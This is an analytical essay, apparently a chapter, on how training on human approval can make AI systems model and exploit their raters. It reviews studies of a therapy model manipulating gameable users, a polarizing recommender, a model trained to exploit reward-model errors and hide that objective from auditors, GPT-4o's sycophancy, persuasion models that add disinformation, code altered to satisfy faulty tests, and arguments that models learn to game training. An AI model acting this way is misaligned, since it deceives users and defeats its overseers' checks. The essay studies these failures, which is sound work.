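### What the reasoning traces show

To investigate why a therapy model did this, Williams and colleagues gave it a private scratchpad to reason on before it replied. They had trained the model without a scratchpad, on users of whom 10 per cent were gameable. They compared its reasoning about two copies of the same user, one described with gameable traits and one without.

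In the traces, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In many, it was also willing to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit, and in a few it expressed openly harmful motives without that justification. Sometimes it misread the user's situation in a way that made the rewarded advice look reasonable. When the experimenters confronted the model, it either refused to continue or "admitted" that it had tailored its replies.

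These traces would be evidence of an intention to manipulate if they showed what actually caused the replies. Williams and colleagues do not conclude that they do, because earlier research found that models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reach their answers. They call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do.

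The appeals to the user's welfare are ambiguous in another way. The model may sincerely represent its advice as helpful, or training may have changed the advice and the model then wrote the kind of explanation that usually accompanies advice. In the second case, the scratchpad's description of the user would not have influenced the reply.

### A recommender that profiles and polarizes

A much simpler system can learn a targeted strategy without producing any text. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulate a program that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The program earns a point whenever the user clicks.

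Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on each kind of article. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance for the others. The simulation also includes a simplified form of polarization, based on evidence from social media. Recommending an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

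The program's only input is how many articles of each kind it has recommended and how many the user clicked. It has no variable for political opinion. It uses *Q-learning*, a method that estimates how much reward will follow each possible next recommendation, given those counts.

With left-wing users, the program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mixed centrist and left-wing articles, which showed it how the user responded. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these earned few clicks. It then recommended left-wing articles to the user, who had become more left-wing. With right-wing users, it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. It could not usefully polarize the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

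Giving up clicks in the middle can increase the total. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average from the strong left user if nothing changed. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75 per cent limit, those ten would get one click and the twenty left-wing articles that followed would get 15. The gain in the simulation need not have been this large. A crude alternative, which recommended articles at random ten times and then stuck with whatever had done best, got about as many clicks as the learned strategy. Perhaps it helped that a few of its random recommendations were polarizing. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy.

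The same stages appeared with simulated users who were not part of the program's training. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not claim to have shown what happens on real platforms, since they built the polarization into the simulation and used a small-scale learning method. The simulation does show that a program can profile someone and then change them without language or an explicit description of their beliefs.

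The estimates of future clicks are still a kind of prediction about the user, so the program is a borderline case between a cue-conditioned policy and a predictive selector model. But it can't apply those predictions very flexibly. If someone told the program that this user would never become more partisan, it would have no way to use the information and would still recommend right-wing articles in the second quarter.

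### Is targeting regressional or adversarial?

One could argue that the therapy model's behaviour is regressional, because the training loop only selects on an imperfect measure. Appeal adds a lot to the ratings of a few users, and a visible cue distinguishes them, so selection picks up the error with those users and hardly anywhere else. This account needs no adversary, but it does need more than independent noise, because gameable users reward advice that is worse than the model's original advice. Their ratings tend to fall as merit rises, as the official's did when candid plans put her off.

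The argument for calling it adversarial is based on where the failures occur. The model behaves well with 98 per cent of users and passes the public tests, but gives harmful advice to the people least likely to object. An auditor who looks at averages would miss almost all of this harm, just as the official's auditor missed the construction firm. The case also resembles a cobra effect, since an incentive turned a mostly harmless model into a harmful one. When the filter removed lies about bookings, the model learned another way to please users.

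But the other way emerged through renewed training. Williams and colleagues trained the booking model with the filter in place from the start, so nobody saw a finished model run into an obstacle and devise a way around it. The search took place during training, across thousands of rated conversations, and the trained model may contain only the results.

This supports the view that the behaviour is neither noise nor the pursuit of the model's own goal. It is too systematic to be noise, and no experiment here establishes that the finished model has such a goal. The bee orchid is a closer comparison, although it offers the same flower to every insect, while the therapy model has learned to respond differently to different users. The recommender also fits causal Goodhart, because its recommendations change the preferences that clicks are supposed to reveal.

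"Neither" seems the best description on this evidence. Targeting requires that a visible cue predict the rater's error and that training act on that connection. The finished model doesn't have to look for errors. The belief-change test could show whether the model does more than follow the cue. In that test, the model would learn that a user who seems gullible in every visible way rewards only blunt advice. If the model then became blunt, the adversarial label would be more plausible.

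### Feedback from real users

These cue experiments used simulated users, but developers have run into related problems with real ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in production, reports that models trained to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to concrete answers but not to useful clarifying questions, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery.

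The share of positive ratings also differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A predictor could therefore score well by detecting the activity rather than the quality of the reply. The team now uses these predictors only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

The most prominent case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

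The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

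OpenAI changed several things at once, so this account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The behaviour looks more like a general shift towards agreement, which training can produce when agreement pleases raters on average. The account does not describe a model that picked out vulnerable users. OpenAI did report that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Cues about individual raters could also accumulate in memory.

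Approval then influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model did well on these measures, as would be expected if training had made it better at winning approval. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

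## What changes when a proposer is told about its selector?

A proposer learns from ratings only about the kinds of draft it has already tried. If it has never put a photograph of children on bicycles on a plan's cover, it cannot learn from ratings that the official approves almost anything with such a photograph. It could learn this from one line in a memo by the official's former assistant. If its next plan had that kind of cover, the memo would be the obvious explanation, since the proposer had never been rewarded for one.

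### A model that learned its grader's weaknesses

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku information about reward models, the equivalent of the assistant's memo.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring chocolate in any recipe, favouring a style of naming variables that Python programmers normally avoid, and marking down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Another language model then wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, which presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. The documents' fictional background stressed that users did not share the reward models' preferences. Training on the documents raised the average probability that Haiku gave to the right answers on multiple-choice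 questions about them from 42 to 90 per cent.

Next, the researchers trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for each error exploited. They held back the other five:

- putting a colour word in answers written in Spanish
- complimenting users who write in Chinese
- leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment
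- urging people to call 911 in discussions of law
- following a poem with extra verses about the poem itself

They also removed any training example where one of these five could have applied. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it could.

| Stage of training | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
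| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, exploitation of the held-out errors rose only from 17 to 20 per cent.

### Why the held-out errors matter

The simplest explanation for the held-out behaviours is that the model learned to do what it believed reward models like, and used its beliefs about them to work out what to do in new cases. The trained and held-out behaviours have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models like them. Neither a habit of putting chocolate in recipes nor a cue-conditioned policy that associates recipes with chocolate and Python with odd variable names would give the model a reason to compliment someone who writes in Chinese.

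Marks and colleagues draw the same distinction. An ordinary model trained on human feedback shows the behaviours that its reward model rated highly during training. A model that is sycophantic towards reward models will also adopt a new behaviour when it learns that reward models rate that behaviour highly. This distinction is close to the belief-change test.

They also tested this directly by giving the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article, on solar panels for instance, and checked whether the answer contained a pointless code block. To control for general suggestibility, they ran the same test with articles that attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The original model was about equally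 likely to adopt the preference whether it was attributed to reward models or to one of these groups. By the end of training, the model was more likely to adopt it when it was attributed to reward models.

That second result is harder to interpret than the first, because a model that had not seen the documents also became more responsive to reward models' preferences, though less so on average. The researchers do not know why this happened.

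The held-out result may also be flawed, because a manual check found a few training examples that used held-out errors despite the filter, and the documents might have helped the model learn from them. So the researchers ran a version with no imitation stage, and exploitation of the held-out errors still rose. Even without that stage, reinforcement learning could reward an answer that happened to contain both a trained error and a held-out one. The researchers think any such pairing would probably reflect a shared idea of what reward models rate highly, since most documents discussed only one error.

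Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found features associated with text about reward-model errors. Two of these were active on more than 90 per cent of ordinary requests, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Altering such features changed how readily the model exploited both trained and held-out errors, although for some errors the effect was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The model therefore seems to use these features, but nobody has fully explained how.

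This is good evidence of a predictive selector model. It provides little evidence either way about a causal one, because the fictional background stated that nobody had found out why reward models had these preferences, so the model had no explanation to learn.

### What a deliberately built model can show

The researchers built this behaviour on purpose. They wrote down the grader's weaknesses. To produce examples for imitation, they instructed a model to maximise its reward-model score and plan how in a private scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad. The reward for exploiting errors came from a simulated grader, because real reward models penalised answers that exploited those errors. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to serve its grader and exploit weaknesses it was never rewarded for exploiting, but not whether ordinary training produces such a model, or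 how often. Marks and colleagues note that real objectives probably emerge from many diffuse influences, and that the training data may never state them.

The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, and it failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. It identified less than 15 per cent of the behaviours and could not rule out that training had simply rewarded the ones it found. Either a collection of habits or a single aim could explain a list of quirks, so the fourth team had the same problem as someone who tries to identify a proposer by reading its drafts.

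### Competing for an audience

Real audiences sometimes explain their choices, though they don't publish lists of their weaknesses. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such explanations make a model more persuasive.

They fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played every character, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

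The simpler training method keeps the version that most of the audience preferred and trains the model to produce it. The other method also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. It minimises

loss = −log π(*m*) − λ · Σ log π(*t*<sub>i</sub>)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, *m* is the winning message and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the comment from audience member *i*. El and Zou set λ to 1 and used all 20 comments. Without the last term, this is the simpler method.

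The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The 6.3 per cent sales gain came from Llama trained only on winning pitches, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained on comments as well, which gained 5.9 per cent in sales. In elections, the vote gain came from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, while the harms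 are relative increases from a rate that was often very low.

The next table groups the results by model. A win rate of 50 per cent means training made no difference. The last column gives the share of messages that an automated detector flagged, for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Win rate, trained on winners | Win rate, winners and comments | Flagged messages: untrained / winners / winners and comments |
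|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% / 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% / 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% / 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% / 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% / 6.6% / 5.5% |

Training on the comments helped a little, but not in every case. When the two trained versions competed directly, the one trained on comments led by an average of 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. Most of the social media lead came from Qwen, since Llama did slightly worse with the comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, and the average leads were 1.5, 1.2 and 2.2 points.

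The comments had no consistent effect on deception. With them, Qwen produced more disinformation on social media and less misrepresentation in sales, while the amount of disinformation Llama produced in elections did not change. Most of the rise in flagged messages appeared when the models were trained on winners alone.

### Did the comments teach the model about its audience?

The model predicted 20 people's reactions in an exercise separate from writing pitches. Making these predictions may have taught it to model its selector, but El and Zou did not test whether it used them when it wrote a pitch. The request for a pitch also contained no description of the audience, so the model could have learned at most what this sort of audience tends to like.

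The writer may also have picked up GPT-4o-mini's style by learning to imitate the comments, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, and an audience played by GPT-4o-mini may prefer that style. El and Zou acknowledge this possibility. Another of their results fits this explanation, though it also fits others. When they trained GPT-4o-mini as the writer for the original audience, adding the comments reduced its gain in sales from 8.1 points to 6.4 and turned a 1.7-point gain on social media into a 1.0-point loss. A writer has less to learn from the audience's comments if it already shares the audience's style or already predicts its reactions well. Training on comments about unrelated products would help separate the effect of style from that of knowledge of the audience.

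People preferred the trained model's sales pitches in one test. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on comments. The trained version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its result with the simulated audience. The significance calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported. No human audience compared the two training methods, so nobody knows whether the comments would help with real buyers.

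### How far the deception figures can be trusted

GPT-4o checked the messages for disinformation and populism, using narrower criteria than those labels suggest. A message counted as disinformation if it introduced any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The detector would catch that error but miss a false statement without numbers. It would also flag a correct figure that came from outside the source. For populism, the detector looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken".

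El and Zou checked each detector by hand on ten flagged and ten unflagged messages. Four of the five did well, and the one for unsafe encouragement did less well. But a sample this small and evenly split can't precisely measure false alarms for a detector that flags only two messages in a hundred.

The size of the effect also varies widely. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and all three detector runs gave nearly the same figures. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is much less certain. It amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand, and in two of the three runs the detector flagged exactly the same share before and after training. When the audience was described by age and income, election disinformation did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences.

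The competitive pressure doesn't depend on the exact figures. A win rate measures success against a rival, so if two sellers train their models in the same way, their gains should roughly cancel out, but any added misrepresentation would remain. A seller who stopped training would lose customers to the other, which is why El and Zou call the result a race to the bottom.

However, competition does not necessarily reward the most deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that models bidding against each other deceived in most cases without being invited to. When the rules explicitly allowed deception, the density of deception in GPT-5's single-round bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but its win rate did not improve. In contests of several rounds, some of the stronger models won 80 per cent of the time when the rules didn't mention deception and 66 per cent when the rules allowed it. If moderate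 deception wins more often than constant deception, selection by an audience will favour it, and it is also harder to notice.

### Revising for the same reader

The official might also send a plan back with comments and a mark out of ten, and ask for another version. The proposer learns what she wants from her comments, without further training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied an automated version of this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One copy of a model revised college application essays, and another copy commented on each version and scored it. After five rounds of revision, human readers scored the essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

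With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and the human readers agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues varied whether the writer and the judge, two copies of the same model, each saw one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from human scores when both copies saw the same number of rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. If the writer were studying the judge, the gap should have been larger than when both saw one round, because one copy had more information. Whether the copies shared a history mattered most, although with only 23 essays in each setting, a smaller gap may have remained when their histories differed.

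Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge, being the same model, share blind spots, so the essay drifts towards something that both misjudge. This explanation is incomplete, because a third copy of the model that had not seen the conversation gave the finished essays scores close to the human ones. If the text exploited a blind spot of the model, this copy should have overrated it too. The inflated scores seem to depend on having followed the revisions. A judge that sees its own advice adopted may expect the next version to be better, and a human official might react the same way. In that case, the score rises without the writer having inferred anything about the judge.

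Newer systems show related failures. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from faulty tests that rejected correct programs. Even recent models often changed correct code to satisfy the tests, and training on examples of faulty feedback only partly reduced the problem. The feedback accurately showed what the grader would accept but misrepresented the task, and the models followed the grader. They may have assumed the tests were correct, as many programmers would.

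A case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) looks more like deliberate tailoring. An automated optimizer rewrote another model's instructions, and a judge scored that model's explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of them. The preamble added no content, but the scores went up. According to the paper, the optimizer had noticed the judge's preference. But a blind search that kept the highest-scoring instructions could have produced the same preamble, so the result alone doesn't establish that the optimizer had a model of the judge.

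### New weaknesses, or the same ones sooner?

To see what information adds, it helps to know which weaknesses a model finds without it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as its only judge. Some judges of this kind will accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. A model can't learn such a trick until it happens to produce it and the judge happens to accept it, so the researchers calculated

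exposure = *N* · *p* · *a*

where *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the share of answers in which the model already uses the trick, and *a* is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

Before training, the model was taught to use 14 tricks at different low rates. In the 12 main runs where it came to exploit a trick, the first one it exploited was always the one it had been taught to use most often. That was also the trick the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. A model that learns from reward alone therefore tends to find weaknesses in the judge that are near its existing behaviour, and these may not be the judge's worst.

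Some of a selector's weaknesses are so far from the proposer's existing behaviour that the proposer will probably never find them. Without the preparatory training, Lyu and colleagues found only 19 uses of any trick in 174,760 answers, and the model exploited none of the tricks within 300 steps. At 256 answers per step, that is about 0.03 uses per step. The tricks that took hold had been rewarded at least 234 times first. At the original rate, reaching 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every attempt.

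One of the judges accepted an opening brace on 63 per cent of problems. If someone told the model about the brace and it tried one in 4 per cent of its answers, it would earn about 6.5 rewards per step from that judge and reach 234 in 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues did not test a model with such information, and the calculation ignores how the rate grows during training. But it shows how information could speed up discovery enough for a model to find, within the hour, a weakness it would otherwise almost certainly miss in a training run of limited length.

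The experiment with Haiku shows both effects. When Marks and colleagues left out the imitation stage, reinforcement learning still taught the model to exploit errors if it had read the documents. When they left out the documents too, the model learned poorly, probably because it seldom tried the behaviours that would have earned a reward. The effect on held-out errors goes beyond faster learning. Exploiting these errors did not affect the reward, so more training on the same reward would have given the model little reason to exploit them unless it had information about the grader.

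The audience's comments in El and Zou's experiment seem to have made the same effect only slightly larger. They came from the same choices that decided the winners, and they explained reactions to pitches the model had already written. A description of an audience's untested weaknesses might add much more. In the official's case, the assistant's memo would probably help the proposer more than another hundred of her comments on ordinary plans.

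Information about a grader has little effect unless the model also has a reason to use it. After reading half a million documents about reward models' preferences, Haiku could answer questions about those preferences, but it exploited the held-out errors only slightly more often than before. Part of the reason is that the researchers put a tag in front of each document, which kept what the model read somewhat separate from how it behaved in conversation. Without the tag, reading the documents made the model exploit the errors more often, even before any training rewarded it for doing so.

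## When does training favour a proposer that models its selector?

Haiku could describe its graders' preferences long before it acted on them much. A proposer that models its selector will use that model more if doing so earns better ratings, and a small calculation shows when it does.

Suppose that 70 per cent of officials prefer a confident tone and 30 per cent prefer a plain one. Each official rates a plan +1 if it has the tone she prefers and −1 if it doesn't. A proposer that always uses a confident tone averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second proposer predicts which tone each official prefers and uses it. If its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they are right only 70 per cent of the time, it averages 0.4, the same as the first proposer.

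If a share *p* of officials like confidence, a proposer that always sounds confident gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1. A proposer that judges whether each official likes confidence, with accuracy *a*, gets 2*a* − 1, so it does better only when *a* is greater than *p*.

| Share who like confidence | Always confident | Judges with 70% accuracy | Judges with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
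| 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, every official has the same weakness, and a proposer that trusts its own faulty judgements does worse than the habit. A more sensible proposer would ignore those judgements and always sound confident, and would then do as well as the habit but no better.

Judgement must still be more than 70 per cent accurate to beat the habit if the alternative to a confident draft is a bland one that nobody rewards or punishes. Judgement that is 90 per cent accurate is then worth 0.6 instead of 0.8.

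The calculation doesn't depend on how the proposer tells officials apart. A policy that switches tone according to the letterhead could get the same 0.8 as a proposer with a detailed model of the official's mind. Training therefore favours a selector model only if selectors differ and leave readable cues, and even then it may not.

### The training conditions

For training to favour a proposer that models its selector, approval has to change the proposer. Picking among a frozen model's drafts can favour tailored ones, but the model can get better at tailoring only if it is trained on the official's ratings. In an intermediate case, a company trains several models and releases the one that users prefer. That choice can favour a system that models its users well, even if it was never trained on their ratings.

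Selectors also have to differ in ways that call for different drafts. If one confident cost table persuades every official, their differences in age, party and temper don't matter. Variety can also come from the tasks. An official who has only ever rated transport plans may next ask for a hospital plan, and a proposer that can predict what will reassure her has an advantage over one that only knows she likes trams. Tastes can also change over time. A habit fades only after it has led to bad ratings, whereas a proposer that models the official can adapt as soon as it learns of the change. Training rewards this flexibility only if such changes happen during training.

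A proposer can tailor its writing to a selector only if it has cues about that selector when it writes. Training with anonymous raters therefore teaches general tricks, while training with users who reveal more about themselves can teach targeted ones. The number of cues also affects whether simple rules are enough. Suppose fifty cues bear on an official's taste and forty choices in a draft depend on it. Linking every cue directly to every choice would take 2,000 rules. If all the cues point to one underlying trait, such as caution about money, a proposer that estimates the trait first needs only ninety links, fifty from the cues to the estimate and forty from the estimate to the choices. If the only cue is a letterhead and the only choice is tone, a direct rule is simpler than estimating the trait first.

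This saving matters only if training favours solutions that use fewer parameters. Carlsmith (2023) discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He suggests that training may favour such solutions because a network can use the parameters it saves to earn more reward elsewhere, but he doubts that the savings are large. He roughly estimates that representing a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model. His estimate concerns a model's goals, though, and rules about thousands of users might take up much more.

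The strength of training also matters, because light training leaves the proposer's initial habits largely in place, even with officials who visibly dislike them. Suppose the proposer judges, with 90 per cent accuracy, which officials prefer a plain tone. About 79 per cent of those it puts in this group really do, so a plain draft earns 1.18 points more from the group, on average, than a confident one. Suppose also that the proposer starts out confident in 90 per cent of its drafts. Under the usual formula for training with a penalty λ on change, where a larger λ means lighter training, it will write plainly for this group 26 per cent of the time if λ is 1, and 92 per cent of the time if λ is 0.25.

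Carlsmith uses *slack* to mean how far a model can fall short of the highest available reward and still survive training. Low-slack training resembles a financial firm that dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind, and high-slack training resembles one whose staff only need to make some profit sometimes. A proposer that earns a reward of 0.4 when it could earn 0.8 will survive only if slack is high. Carlsmith tentatively guesses that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

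Harder training can't make up for a lack of variety, though. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for getting gold coins in places where nothing else is gold. No amount of training pressure will separate a model that wants coins from one that wants anything gold, because both earn the same reward. Similarly, if every official in training likes confidence, the ratings can't separate a proposer that is confident by habit from one that works out what each official wants.

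What the proposer knows before its first rating also matters, because reinforcement can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. A network with no prior training would have to learn what officials are like from scores alone. A language model has already been trained on many complaints, memoirs and committee minutes, so some of its first drafts will probably reflect a guess about the reader, and good ratings can make such guessing more common.

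Pretraining also teaches a model about AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites experiments in which language models changed their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data, even though the descriptions included no sample outputs. Carlsmith expects pretraining to supply plenty of general information, such as how machine learning works, but is less sure about *self-locating* information, such as which model this is and which reward signal is training it.

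### From habits to strategy

A proposer that knows about AI training could adapt to its readers and also reason about the fact that they are grading it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argued that training would push a capable enough model to do this. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains one very powerful model, Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task, with only basic safety measures.

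Alex's raters make systematic mistakes. They hold some false beliefs, prefer answers that fit their politics, and underestimate slow or diffuse harms. In such cases a deceptive answer can earn more reward than an honest one, and Alex is capable enough to notice. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls *playing the training game*, in which Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregards what people intended whenever that earns more reward.

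Cotra thinks a few cases where gaming scores higher than honesty are enough for training to favour gaming. If honesty never scores higher in the other cases, the best strategy overall is to behave well and watch for exceptions. Basic safety measures change where those exceptions are. If Magma, the company in Cotra's scenario, hires more thoughtful raters, its model Alex benefits from learning their blind spots, and if Magma sets traps, Alex benefits from estimating whether it is in one.

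This shows which strategy earns more, but the size of the difference also matters. If deception earns one extra point in one case in a thousand, gaming adds an average of 0.001 points per answer, and only training with very little slack would reliably favour it. Thinking about the game also uses computation. In a toy calculation for a model that first has to reason from its long-term goals to the value of doing well in training, Carlsmith estimates that this reasoning takes about 0.1 per cent of the computation available for earning reward.

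A bigger gap in the argument is that Cotra compares gaming only with honesty. A large set of cue-triggered habits that flattered and concealed in the right places would also beat honesty, and could earn as much reward as Alex does. The argument for strategy over habits works only if Alex's tasks are so varied and new that no set of habits would do as well. Cotra assumes something like this, since Magma wants a creative planner that can handle unfamiliar problems.

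She also assumes very high situational awareness. Alex understands its own position in much more detail than a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Cotra expects this because feedback reveals what raters notice and care about, because developers who want a better assistant will tell the model what it is, and because a model that automates AI research must understand training. Her scenario leaves out designs that divide the work among specialised systems, so a proposer in Drexler's open agency might learn less about its raters than Alex does if its developers were careful.

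Ngo and colleagues treat awareness as a matter of degree. In what they call *situationally-aware reward hacking*, a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice. To do this, it must know which behaviour its supervisors look for and what would displease them, and use that knowledge without prompting. Cruder reward hacking does not require such knowledge. They describe a simulated robot, trained on human feedback to grab a ball, that instead learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to have grabbed the ball.

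Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing the misbehaviour supervisors catch rewards misbehaviour that is harder to catch, and that supervisors may not be able to tell the result from real improvement. That seems right, but it can happen without the system being aware of its supervisors, as it may have with the booking model that learned to talk users out of their trips. Ngo and colleagues also mention digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. Misbehaviour that stops during evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a system understands who is evaluating it.

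Carlsmith says a model is *training-gaming* when it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some part of how that process assigns reward. He compares such a model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets, either because he enjoys good reviews or because he wants the raise.

A model could need only modest awareness to game its training. Carlsmith suggests that it could conclude that doing well by the training signal will probably serve its goals, whichever model it is and whatever the date. Such a model would know that something grades it but might know nothing about the official, so it would still have to learn that she likes trams. A model can therefore game its training without modelling any particular person, although it needs some idea of what earns reward.

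### Does reward have to become the goal?

One objection is that training can select for high ratings without making the proposer want them. In common reinforcement learning methods, a good rating adjusts the network so that the processing that produced the draft is more likely to recur. If the proposer wrote a highly rated plan by working out bus timetables, training strengthens its tendency to do that. Training strengthens thoughts about ratings only if the proposer had such thoughts and they contributed to the draft.

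Selecting for approval selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If every winning plan names a start date, training favours start dates as much as approval, yet nobody expects the proposer to care about start dates for their own sake. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but Carlsmith notes that plenty of people with long-term goals happily use condoms. He attributes this to evolution having left people a lot of slack so far.

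A proposer that already had other goals might avoid coming to care only about ratings. If it cared about good transport, for example, it could foresee that this change would lead it to produce worse transport.

I don't think this objection bears much on selector models, however, because it concerns a proposer's goals, and a selector model is something the proposer uses to pursue them. A proposer that only wanted to be useful might still estimate what the official fears in order to explain a plan clearly. Training on her approval would improve those estimates, partly by teaching the proposer what impresses her.

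The order in which a model learns is a more direct reason for doubt. Training may produce simple habits first and, because these already earn reward, may not go on to produce anything more elaborate. If a letterhead identifies the official's taste with 90 per cent accuracy, a policy that follows it earns 0.8. A policy that models the official using only the letterhead also earns 0.8, so it gains nothing. If it used other clues as well and reached 95 per cent accuracy, it would earn 0.9, an advantage of 0.1. That is a fifth of what it would have gained over the fixed habit of sounding confident.

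A general aim such as "win approval" may not save much learning either. The aim is short, but the proposer still has to learn what wins approval on each kind of task. If those details make up nearly all of what it has to learn, training probably won't favour that aim much over a collection of habits.

These objections are weaker for language models, since pretraining gives them ideas about raters before reinforcement begins. Those ideas about what a reader wants to hear can influence even the first drafts, so habits don't necessarily form first. Cotra's argument also doesn't depend on reward becoming the goal. She allows that Alex's motives might end up as far from reward as human desires are from reproductive fitness, but argues that many such motives would still lead it to play along while people controlled it. That reply assumes ambitious goals, which a proposer with a modest task may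 never develop.

### The behavioral selection model

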